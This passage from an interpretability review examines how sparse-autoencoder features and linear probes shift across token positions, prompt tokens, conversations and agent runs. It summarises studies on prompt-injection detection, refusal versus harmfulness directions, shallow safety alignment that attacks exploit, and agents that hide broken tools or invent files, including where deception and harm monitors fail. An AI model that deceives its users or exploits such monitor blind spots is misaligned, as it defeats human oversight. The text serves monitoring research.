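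The training objective also affects reproducibility. Adding a penalty on the size of the active entries raised the match rate in GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the toy example, the two leaning entries need a total activation of 166.7 (83.3 each), while a single parallel entry needs only 100, so the penalty should favour the parallel one. In practice, the number of partly aligned entries rose from 65 to about 1,300, but 72% of them now recurred between runs. The penalty makes the solution reproducible, though apparently not by replacing the tiles with one parallel entry.

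Even after the repair, only 44–68% of all dictionary entries have a match in another run. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was so unstable, but not why much of the dictionary differs from run to run.

### Past the last training position

An SAE can also fail because its training texts were too short. This is clearest at the input to GPT-2's first layer, where the residual stream is just the token's vector plus a learned position vector, so one can list every possible input by pairing every token with every position.

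One SAE for this layer has 24,576 entries and was trained on texts 128 tokens long. About 50 of the entries are positional, meaning that they fire over a certain range of positions for most tokens. There are fewer positional entries than positions because neighbouring position vectors are very similar, so one entry can cover a range.

Up to position 128, the entries for particular words are stable. Beyond it, the reconstruction error jumps well above what a random vector of similar length would give. Positional entries for the first 128 positions fire again at much later ones. The word entries become noisy, and some fire on unrelated words. For example, an entry for arrows such as "->" also fires on the token "leep" late in the text.

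At this layer, the failure of the word entries is an offset shift in its purest form. An entry with encoder direction e and bias b computes

score = e · token + e · position + b

and its activation is the score if that is positive and zero otherwise. The position term is the same for every token at a given position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving from position 50 to position 600 adds 3 to the arrow entry's score.

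| | Position 50 | Position 600 |
|---|---|---|
| "->" | 5 | 8 |
| "leep" | −2 | 1 |

The entry now fires on both tokens, but the gap between them is still 7, and a threshold of 3 would separate them again. Training kept the position term harmless only for the first 128 position vectors.

This also suggests a repair that needs no labelled data. GPT-2 takes its position vectors from a fixed table, so one could replace a late position vector with one from the first 128 positions before encoding. The word entries would then behave as they did in training. Positional entries can't be repaired this way. If one gives the same score at positions 70 and 600, no threshold can separate those positions.

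The exact repair works only at this layer, because later blocks mix position with content. But the risk extends to later layers, since Song and Zhong found a large position component in GPT-2's activations averaged over all layers. Training the SAE further on some longer texts might fix the problem there.

### Rotary models seem to cope better

A rotary model's residual stream contains no position vectors, so its SAE doesn't receive an unfamiliar one at position 129. SAEs for Pythia, a rotary model, don't seem to break down in the same way. In Delisle and Tan's results for Pythia-160M, the error outside the dominant direction fell slightly between 128 and 2,049 tokens, which is consistent with this. But this result tests the SAE past its training length only if it was trained on texts shorter than 2,049 tokens.

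Lieberum and colleagues measured error by position in Gemma 2 9B, which also uses rotary encoding, on texts of 1,024 tokens. For all three kinds of SAE they trained on the middle layer, the error started near zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens.

| What the SAE rebuilds | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| attention output | keeps rising, but almost flat after 100 tokens |
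| feed-forward output | peaks at about the tenth token, then falls slightly |
| residual stream | keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to use, while feed-forward blocks handle more local processing, such as recognising short phrases. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE gets worse, because the activations of the first few tokens, which have little context, are probably less varied and easier to reconstruct. The effect of position on the model's predictions would be more informative, but it was too noisy to measure well.

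None of these curves has a jump like GPT-2's at position 128, but they do show that an SAE's error on very short prompts can understate its error on ordinary text. The curves stop at 1,024 tokens, and a rotary model can still produce unfamiliar activations when it runs past its training length, as Dong and colleagues found with TinyLlama. There is no reason to expect an SAE trained on shorter texts to reconstruct those activations well.

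### How long a feature lasts

Later activations also differ from early ones because they contain more accumulated context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for individual SAE entries in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After an entry fired, they tracked how much later activations stayed raised along its direction. The effect was still visible 512 tokens later in natural documents, but fell to about zero well before that in a control made of sentences from unrelated documents. Their fitted curves imply that the effect after 512 tokens is about 14% of the effect after one token in natural text, and less than 1% in the control.

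Luo and colleagues cite a related result from *Priors in Time*, in which Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations between a model's activations change along a text, and that earlier activations partly predict later ones. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, so it doesn't account for either pattern. A threshold chosen on short texts may therefore be wrong late in a long document on one subject, where the subject's direction has been active for hundreds of tokens.

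Luo and colleagues designed an SAE that carries information forward. Each entry has a state h, which mixes its previous value with the current activation a:

h(t) = λ · h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

Training sets a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each entry. Entries with λ near zero are fast and follow the current token, while those with a higher λ are slow and average over many tokens. Fast entries mostly respond to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No.", and slow ones to subjects, such as cosmology.

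The learned values hardly depended on the length of the training texts. For Pythia-160M, the median λ was 0.12 with 32-token texts and 0.15 with 512-token texts, and the 95th percentile rose from 0.39 to 0.50. With a λ of 0.5, half of the state is gone after one token and 97% after five. Even 32 tokens is much longer than almost any entry's memory, so there was little reason for longer texts to change the values. The result therefore doesn't show that an SAE trained on 512 tokens would work at 100,000.

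Luo and colleagues also tested these SAEs as detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They replayed recorded agent sessions through Gemma-2-2B, trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't simply detect the agent's harmful action. Fast entries and standard SAEs detected the injection best at the original token, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens, where the slowest 1% of entries kept a clearer signal. Steering along the directions of those slowest entries also had the largest effect on whether Gemma reported an injection.

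The carried state alone probably can't explain this. The highest λ among the Gemma examples that Luo and colleagues list is 0.918, which leaves about 1% of the state after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. An entry would need a λ of about 0.99 to keep even 3% after 350 tokens. Unless the signal comes from a few entries with λ close to the upper limit, the slow entries must be firing again on later tokens because the model's own activations still contain traces of the injection. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the carried state and this renewed firing contribute. Renewed firing would be better for a monitor, because it would mean the monitor could still read the information from the model's activations at later tokens.

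Either an offset shift or a direction change could explain the falling accuracy of the standard SAEs, and refitting only the threshold at each distance would help to tell which.

### What a feature label can claim

Like the neuron descriptions discussed earlier, labels for dictionary entries, such as "references to patents", come from top-activating excerpts. These excerpts are often short, and so are the texts that researchers use to train and test the dictionaries.

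| Use | Length in tokens |
|---|---|
| training the GPT-2 SAE with positional entries | 128 |
| training Delisle and Tan's SAEs | up to 128 |
| excerpts for their automatic descriptions | up to 33 |
| most of their tests of public dictionaries, including Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope | 128 |
| training Luo and colleagues' main SAEs | 256 |
| excerpts for their automatic descriptions | 1,024 |
| scoring Gemma Scope | 1,024 |

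Training texts can be shorter than the length limits. Delisle and Tan cut each Wikipedia entry at 128 tokens, but many entries end sooner, and the average in their samples was below 80. Positions near 128 are therefore much rarer in the training data than positions near 10. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the first 128 positions hold about 0.1% of the tokens.

A label based on 33-token excerpts describes only what the entry responds to within 33 tokens. If an entry fires on "account number" only when the text has mentioned fraud 200 tokens earlier, the excerpts will show the account numbers but not the mention of fraud. The usual check also misses this dependence, because a second language model uses the label to predict where the entry fires in new excerpts that are just as short. A high score therefore shows only that the label works for excerpts of that length.

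Longer excerpts help but may not be enough. Luo and colleagues found that even with 1,024 tokens of context, automatic descriptions predicted fast entries better than slow ones, with scores of 0.93 versus 0.84 in Pythia and 0.89 versus 0.79 in Gemma. Many slow entries follow a subject through a long passage, a pattern that is hard to recognise from the tokens where they fire.

A label can therefore describe the kind of text an entry responded to in a certain model, over the range of positions that the examples cover. It should also include whether the texts began with a start marker and which tokens the developers left out. Without this information, a user can't tell whether any evidence supports a reading at the first token or at position 50,000.

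Extending the claim to longer inputs requires testing whether the entry still fires on matching passages placed late in long texts, and whether it does not fire on unrelated text placed there. The GPT-2 arrow entry would fail the second test. Searching only for the strongest examples can miss such errors, since a false firing on "leep" may be weaker than a true one on an arrow. The test therefore has to sample late tokens at random and compare how often the entry fires on them with how often it fires on similar tokens near the start.

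## The same concept read at different tokens of a prompt

Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which token to read. In a chat prompt, the choice is usually between the user's words and the template, the fixed tokens that the software puts around every message. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) lists five template tokens between the user's message and the answer in Gemma 3 4B: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another line break. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these. All five come within a few positions of the end of the request, so token position and context length hardly change, yet a probe can give different results at each.

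Template tokens are convenient because they are the same in every prompt. If their activations differ between two prompts, the difference must come through attention to the earlier text. At the end of the request, activations also differ because one request ends in "cake" and another in "bomb".

### The refusal direction

Refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and compare the average activations at each template token i and layer l:

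r(i, l) = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

With five template tokens and 34 layers, Gemma 3 4B has 170 candidate directions, one for each pair of token and layer. The researchers keep the one that best controls refusal when they add it to the residual stream or remove it. They therefore choose the token for its effect on the output.

Researchers have often used the same direction to measure harmfulness, but the search that finds it isn't designed for that. The search covers only template tokens, and the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in the data, so the averages can't separate harm from the refusal that follows. Suppose a model receives 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, answers 5 of the harmful ones and refuses 5 of the harmless ones. A probe that predicts refusal perfectly will correctly label 90 of the 100 requests as harmful or harmless.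 But it will miss all five harmful requests that the model answers, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mismatched requests to tell the two apart. They took activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At each token, they formed one cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the mismatched requests tended to be closer to.

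| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| harmful, but answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| harmless, but refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

Activations group by harm at the end of the request and by how the model will respond a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues found the grouping by harm only at the last token of the request, not at neighbouring tokens, so a monitor that reads one token too late could miss it. Later activations may still contain information about harm. The comparison mostly reflects whatever separates the two clusters most strongly, and a trained probe might find harm along a weaker direction.

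The difference between the two cluster centres at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1 in Llama 2. A probe that used the refusal direction at the end of the request would therefore keep about a tenth of the gap between the centres. If the centres were six standard deviations apart and the spread was the same in both directions, the gap would shrink to 0.6 standard deviations and AUROC would fall from nearly 100% to 66%. This would be a direction change, because adjusting the threshold could not restore the lost separation. The spread may differ between directions, so only a direct transfer test would show the actual loss.

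Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

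The cake result is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is a typical refusal word. The harmful example in Zhao and colleagues' slides is more informative. Without steering, the model answers "Certainly" to a request about making a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the direction made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". In a later discussion, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may produce refusal words directly and need not represent a decision to decline.

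They also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harm clusters at the end of the request. It was 75% accurate on harmful requests to Qwen2 that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. The harmfulness signal also changed little when fine-tuning taught the model to accept harmful requests. Harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a detector at the end of the request probably needs training examples from every category it should cover.

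### Where safety training takes effect

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose that chat models rely too heavily on the template tokens for safety decisions. They call this "template-anchored safety alignment" and report that it is widespread among aligned models and helps explain why attacks succeed. They also find detaching the safety mechanisms from the template promising.

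Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar pattern when models judged whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, a task unrelated to safety. Laubrock copied activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version at chosen tokens, then measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text. The measure was d′, which is roughly the distance between the two groups of scores in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 76%, and a negative value means the scores rank the two kinds of text in the wrong order.

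The base version of Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, had a d′ of 0.43 for summaries of textbook chapters. The table shows the results when Laubrock copied the base version's activations into the fine-tuned version at layer 16 of 32.

| Tokens with copied activations | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|
| none | −0.04 |
| the text to be judged | −0.11 |
| the words after the text | 0.41 |

At this depth, the activations at tokens after the text carried nearly all of the difference between the two versions. In earlier layers, the text tokens also carried part of it in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the other model that Laubrock examined this way. These prompts had no chat template, only a plain question and the German word for "answer". So template tokens may matter mainly because they come between the request and the answer, and other tokens in the same place could have the same effect.

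Safety training also has an uneven effect within the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with their base versions one output token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

D(t) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to v as token t of the answer, after the same prompt and the same earlier tokens. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two continuations are possible. If the aligned model gives 95% to a refusal and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is 2.65 nats. If the probabilities are 55% and 50%, the divergence is 0.005 nats.

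Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was large mainly at the first few output tokens, and they call this "shallow safety alignment". In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern and look for its cause in training dynamics. Several known attacks exploit this concentration on the first tokens.

How to interpret this measure depends on the text of the answer. Once an answer has begun with an apology and a refusal, a base model would probably continue the same way, so a small divergence there would be harmless. On an answer that complies with a harmful request, a small divergence means safety training has done little to change the continuation.

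We can't classify this result as an offset shift or a direction change, because the divergence compares output probabilities, not directions in activation space. A probe might still read harmfulness at the fiftieth output token, even if safety training has hardly changed what the model writes there.

Qi and colleagues propose two changes to training. One extends safety training past the first few tokens, which made models more robust to some common attacks. The other limits how far later fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the initial tokens, which makes the protection harder to undo but no deeper. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, also constrain selected "safety tokens" during fine-tuning, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal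 directions across the prompt and the response. Training of this kind could change the activations that a probe reads, so developers would need to retest existing probes afterwards.

### Moving a correctness probe to another token

A direct test of transfer is to train a probe at one token and apply it unchanged at another. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) did this with three small models that answered trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes at that word to predict whether the verdict was right. They then applied the same probes at the last token of the answer, without the added word, to detect correct answers.

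The table gives AUROC for Bhandari and colleagues' main probe, a small neural network. The last column is for separate probes of the same design that they trained at the end of the answer.

| Model | At the added word | Moved to the end of the answer | Trained at the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 76% | 70% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% | not significant | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 73% | not significant | 62% |

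Simpler linear probes did little better after the move. Two of the three reached an AUROC of about 56% on Llama, and none scored significantly above chance on Qwen. With at least 1,200 test examples and a cut-off of p = 0.001, the Qwen scores must have been below roughly 55%. They could have been far below 50%, because the test could only detect scores above chance.

For the linear probes, this looks like a direction change, since an offset shift would leave AUROC at the new token unchanged. The neural network's result is harder to classify, because adding the same vector to every activation can change the order of its scores. In Gemma, the network still ranks answers fairly well, but an AUROC of 70% doesn't show that its old threshold would work at the new token.

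The label also changed along with the token, which makes the failures less surprising. In the training data, "True" and "False" each followed correct answers half the time, and wrong answers half the time, so knowing only that an answer is correct doesn't help predict whether the added word is right. The probe has to detect whether the word agrees with the answer, and at the end of the answer there is no added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may itself combine the word with the answer's correctness. If so, it lacks one of its two inputs when applied at the end of the answer.

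On this view, Gemma's success needs more explanation than the other two models' failures. Gemma may have a general signal for "the latest statement is right", which would apply both to an answer and to a verdict on it. To separate the effect of the token from that of the label, one could train a probe for plain correctness at the added word and then apply it at a different token.

### The same token in another model or with other words

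Laubrock also tested whether probes transfer between a base model and its post-trained version, in both directions, at the same place in the prompt. Averaged over the models, transfer lowered d′ by at most 0.15 for probes that read the text. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A drop in d′ from 2.5 to 1.0 would reduce AUROC from 96% to 76%.

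This is the clearest direction change among these tests. Laubrock standardised each model's activations separately, which removes a constant offset, and d′ doesn't depend on the threshold. The change was partial, since most of the moved probes still worked to some extent. New probes also worked at the last token of the post-trained models, although in four of the six model families they performed worse than in the base model on at least one set of texts.

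The contrast between the two places may be smaller than it appears in these figures. Many probes on the text had the maximum score, which can hide a moderate loss. Scores on the short chat messages had more room to fall, yet the largest loss there was only 0.16. Averaging over many tokens may also have made the text probes more stable than the others, which read a single token. Still, a developer who updates a model has more reason to retrain a probe at the last token than one that reads the whole text.

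In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted upon, as in "The doctor treated the lawyer." They kept the model and token the same between training and testing but changed the words, training on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and testing on a pair the probe had not seen, such as driver and passenger. At the token for the person in question, accuracy on new pairs was 59–64% across three models. At the end of the sentence, it was about 28%, although probes there were 98–99% accurate on familiar pairs.

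An offset shift can't produce 28% accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and the direction still ranks them correctly, even the worst threshold gives 50%. The probe's direction must therefore have the wrong sign for the new pair. Reversing every prediction would give 72%, which is better than the result at the person's own token. The direction changed between word pairs at one token, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would transfer from one token to the other.

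Dawlah and colleagues attribute the inversion to the probing setup. Perhaps the end of the sentence doesn't indicate whose role the label describes. A rule that picks out the right person among doctors and nurses might then pick out the wrong one among drivers and passengers. This ambiguity doesn't arise at the person's own token. Someone who chose the token by accuracy on familiar pairs could easily choose the end of the sentence and get a probe that is usually wrong on new pairs.

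### When the concept isn't there yet

A probe may fail at an earlier token simply because the model hasn't computed the concept yet. This is certainly true of tokens before the decisive word. The causal mask makes the activations at "How do I make a" identical whether the next word is "cake" or "bomb", so no direction or threshold can separate the two prompts until the probe reads a later token.

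The end of the request and the template tokens all come after the decisive word, so the objection needs to be tested here. The simplest test, as with any change of direction, is to retrain the probe at the token where it failed. If the new probe works, the concept can be read at that token, which settles the question. If it fails, the probe may only be too simple or have too little training data.

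The test has to cover several layers because a concept can appear late in the computation at a single token. Danilov and colleagues looked for features that distinguish ordinary answers, role-play and stories. At the last template token of Gemma 3 4B, they found 18 such features at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22.

The objection doesn't explain the failure on Llama in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, where a new probe at the end of the answer reached 75%. That probe might rely on surface clues such as answer length, but it also reached 69% and 64% on two other question sets, which makes a shortcut specific to the training questions less likely. The objection may be partly right for Qwen, where a new probe reached only 62% at the end of the answer. It doesn't apply to Laubrock's or Dawlah and colleagues' results, because probes trained at the problematic token could read the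 concept there.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request mostly cluster by harm, but a weaker refusal signal could exist there too. A probe for refusal at that token, tested on harmful requests the model answers and harmless requests it refuses, would help settle whether it does.

Reading as late as possible isn't a safe default for a harm monitor either. By the last token of the template, the model has had more computation to detect harm, but the activations there mainly reflect whether it will refuse. A monitor that reads only that token may therefore miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

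## Concept directions that change during a conversation or an agent's task

A probe can work at the start of a conversation and fail at the same kind of token a few turns later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction for factual answers through several conversations with Google's Gemma 3. By the end of some conversations, the direction ranked false answers above true ones.

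### How the factuality direction reverses

The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and about the model itself, with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave each question to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had already answered. A logistic regression learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones using the activation at the answer token. After each turn of a conversation, the researchers asked held-out questions and added up, over all of them,

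margin = score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)

Both answers to a question follow the same text and have the same index, so a shift that affects all scores equally doesn't change the margin between the two answers' scores. A margin below zero therefore means that the direction has changed.

The first test used a prompt of under 80 words telling the model that it was opposite day, with two examples of wrong answers. The margin was negative by the end of the prompt. A direction for ethical answers, found in the same way, also reversed. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

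This may only show that the regression had learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give, which on opposite day is the false one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by truth, so that the new direction worked with or without the prompt. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published discussion of whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

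Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share that were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the qualia result, because the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute. A conversation can also affect answers to questions outside its main topic. On the identity questions, a model that has called itself a god gives fewer correct answers about being a language model.

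The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, as soon as factuality became readable, and remained in the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little change.

### Length, position or content

The science questions came at the same points in the same conversations and did not reverse, so length or position alone did not cause the reversal. Three other tests also suggest that content matters. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker, although the context only grew. Adding a turn in which the model criticised its earlier answers in the chakras conversation moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, requested at ten pages, hardly changed the margin.

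The role the model plays seems to matter more than the topic. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a much weaker effect than the conversation about consciousness. The conversation's length could also contribute, by giving the role more turns to build up. Measuring the effect of length would require a neutral conversation of the same length, and the stories are only a rough substitute.

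Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, controlled for length more directly. They told a model to support or refute a statement and defined the statement's truth vector as the difference between the model's activations for the true and false responses. Then they measured how far this vector turned when they added either a relevant passage or random text with the same number of words. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector 18 to 22 degrees further than random text did. With legal documents, random text often turned it further than the relevant passage did. In two smaller models, relevant passages mostly turned the vector no further than random text did, except when they contradicted the model's knowledge.

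Added text of any kind therefore seems to rotate the vector, and in the larger models content usually rotates it further. But the two responses to a statement differ only in whether the prompt asked to support or refute it, so the vector may represent that instruction instead of truth.

A direction can also drift gradually. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model debate for ten rounds and looked for a direction that shows whether one copy agrees with the other. They fitted the direction separately at each turn, and neighbouring turns gave the most similar directions. The arguments change as the debate gets longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. The result suggests that a probe trained at turn 1 will fit turn 2 better than turn 9.

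### What a reversed probe measures

A reversed probe doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer always match with an ally, so a probe trained on those trials could be measuring either. If it measures the required answer, it will reverse on rival trials, where the two are opposites.

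Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to always lie to rivals. A probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.6% on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trials reached 100%, so the true bit was still readable. It may have been easy to read because it was stated in the prompt.

Retraining the probe, the usual fix when a direction changes, helps only if the new data include cases where the truth and the required answer differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu retrained a probe on ally trials under a new system prompt, and it scored 8.0% on rival trials. An older probe, trained under a different system prompt, scored 98.6% on the same trials.

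The opposite-day examples that Lampinen and colleagues used to train their probe do separate those two, but not the truth from what a character would call true. The reversed direction may therefore represent the view of whichever character the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues also favour explaining the reversal by role-play rather than by a change in what the model knows or believes.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) show how such a reversal can develop across layers. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to lie, its factuality direction was parallel to the one for honest answers in early layers, began to turn at around layer 9 and was nearly opposite in later layers. The model seems to retrieve the fact first and then convert it into the required answer. Copying the activations of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest ones changed the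 answers and turned the direction. Gemma showed no such early stage in the conversations, possibly because the probe read the answer token, and the model may already have converted the fact at earlier tokens.

Role-play doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. When given the role in a system prompt, the model always identified itself as the character. Yet a truth probe gave similar scores to false claims the character would have believed and to other false claims. They tested the probe on separate statements, not answers to questions, and they set up the roles with a prompt or a list of biographical facts, whereas the model in the chakras conversation had already defended the claims for several turns. Either difference could explain why the probe's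 scores didn't reverse in their study.

Some apparent changes in a direction's meaning may be offset shifts. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on first answers to trivia questions and applied it unchanged to later turns. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after being asked again, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and fell when it switched to a wrong one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks an answer's persistence rather than its truth, though the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models.

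The same three results would appear if the probe still tracked truth but all its scores had risen at the second turn. Comparing right and wrong answers within that turn would show whether the direction still separates them.

### Steering in an empty prompt and after a conversation

To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues needed a direction from the token before the answer, because a change at the answer comes too late to affect it. They used general questions to fit a direction that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". In an empty prompt, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes", as expected. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar in both contexts.

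The effect may have reversed because the direction came to mean something else, or because later layers used it differently even though its meaning stayed the same. For example, if a role requires the model to deny what it represents as true, pushing that representation towards "true" could produce more denials. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and because it used a different token, it doesn't test the causal role of the factuality direction. It does show that someone who tunes a steering vector on short prompts could get the opposite of the intended effect later in a conversation. The researchers compared only an empty prompt with a full conversation, so it is unclear at which turn the effect reverses.

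### Deception detectors across an agent's run

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent could report the problem or hide it, for example by inventing a file. The team used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half of them honest and half deceptive. These labels describe what the agent did and don't establish intent.

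For each run, they found the first step that revealed the outcome and used only the steps before it. They averaged the activations over the agent's output in each step and then over steps. A detector compared this average, at every layer, with the averages from known honest and deceptive runs. They trained eight detectors, each leaving out a different number of the last steps before the decision, from zero to seven. They then applied these detectors unchanged to the start of each run.

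| Steps in the average | AUROC |
|---|---|
| all steps before the decision | 89.4% |
| all but the last seven | 90.4% |
| trained and tested on any pair of these eight windows | 78.2–91.4% |
| only the first step (mean of eight detectors) | 51.2% |
| the first ten steps (mean of eight detectors) | 80.0% |

The windows end a fixed number of steps before the decision, while the last two rows use positions counted from the start of the run. In a run with 17 steps before the decision, omitting the last seven leaves the first ten. A detector can therefore work seven steps before the decision but find nothing at the first step. The signal transfers between windows close to the decision but is weak or absent early in the run.

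The transfer is less impressive than it looks because the windows overlap, which guarantees some similarity between them. In the 17-step run, the first ten steps make up 59% of the average over all 17.

The rise from 51% to 80% also needs caution, because it could partly come from the loss of shorter runs. Only runs with at least ten steps before the decision can have a ten-step average, so each point on the curve covers a different set of runs. At eleven steps, most detectors fell back to near chance. An eleventh step changes only a small part of a run's average, so this fall probably comes from losing the shorter runs.

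Run length might also help the detectors. If deceptive runs took longer to reach their decision, they would have more steps in the windows before it, and a detector could use traces of context length in the activations. Counting from the start removes this difference because every run then contributes the same number of steps. To rule out the effect of run length, one could match honest and deceptive runs by length and follow the same runs from the first step to the last.

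Steering worked in this setting. Li and colleagues added the average difference between honest and deceptive runs whenever a detector flagged a run. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, and of the 48 that would have been honest anyway, 35 stayed honest. They didn't compare the effect at different stages of a run, so the result doesn't conflict with the reversal in Gemma.

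### Telling a moved signal from an absent one

A detector can fail because the representation has moved or because there is nothing to detect yet, as with different tokens of a single prompt. Suppose two classes are three standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. If the direction that separates them turns by an angle θ, the gap along the old direction shrinks to 3 cos θ standard deviations.

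| Situation | Old detector's AUROC | New detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| direction unchanged | 98% | 98% |
| turned by 60° | 86% | 98% |
| turned by 90° | 50% | 98% |
| turned by 180° | 2% | 98% |
| nothing to detect | 50% | 50% |

An AUROC far below 50%, like the negative margins in Gemma, shows that the activations still contain related information. An AUROC of 50% can mean either that the signal is absent or that the detector missed it. The detectors that scored 51.2% on the first step could have missed a signal in another direction, since the researchers didn't retrain them on that step. It's more likely that the signal was absent, because many of the agents had probably not yet encountered the broken tool or missing file.

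An experiment with two conversations would separate these cases, one neutral and one in which the model plays a character with views on a topic. Both would be cut at the same token counts, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000. At each cut, the experimenter would add the same questions about the topic with both possible answers, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions can't affect one another. Two probes would then score the answers, one trained on an empty prompt and the other trained at that point in the conversation.

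| Cause | Old probe, neutral conversation | Old probe, relevant conversation | New probe, relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| length shifts all scores | AUROC holds, threshold fails | AUROC holds, threshold fails | works |
| length changes the direction | AUROC falls | AUROC falls | works |
| content changes the direction | AUROC holds | AUROC falls | works |
| content removes the signal | AUROC holds | near 50% | fails |

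The character should be right about some of the questions and wrong about others. If it were always wrong, the new probe could succeed just by reversing the character's answers.

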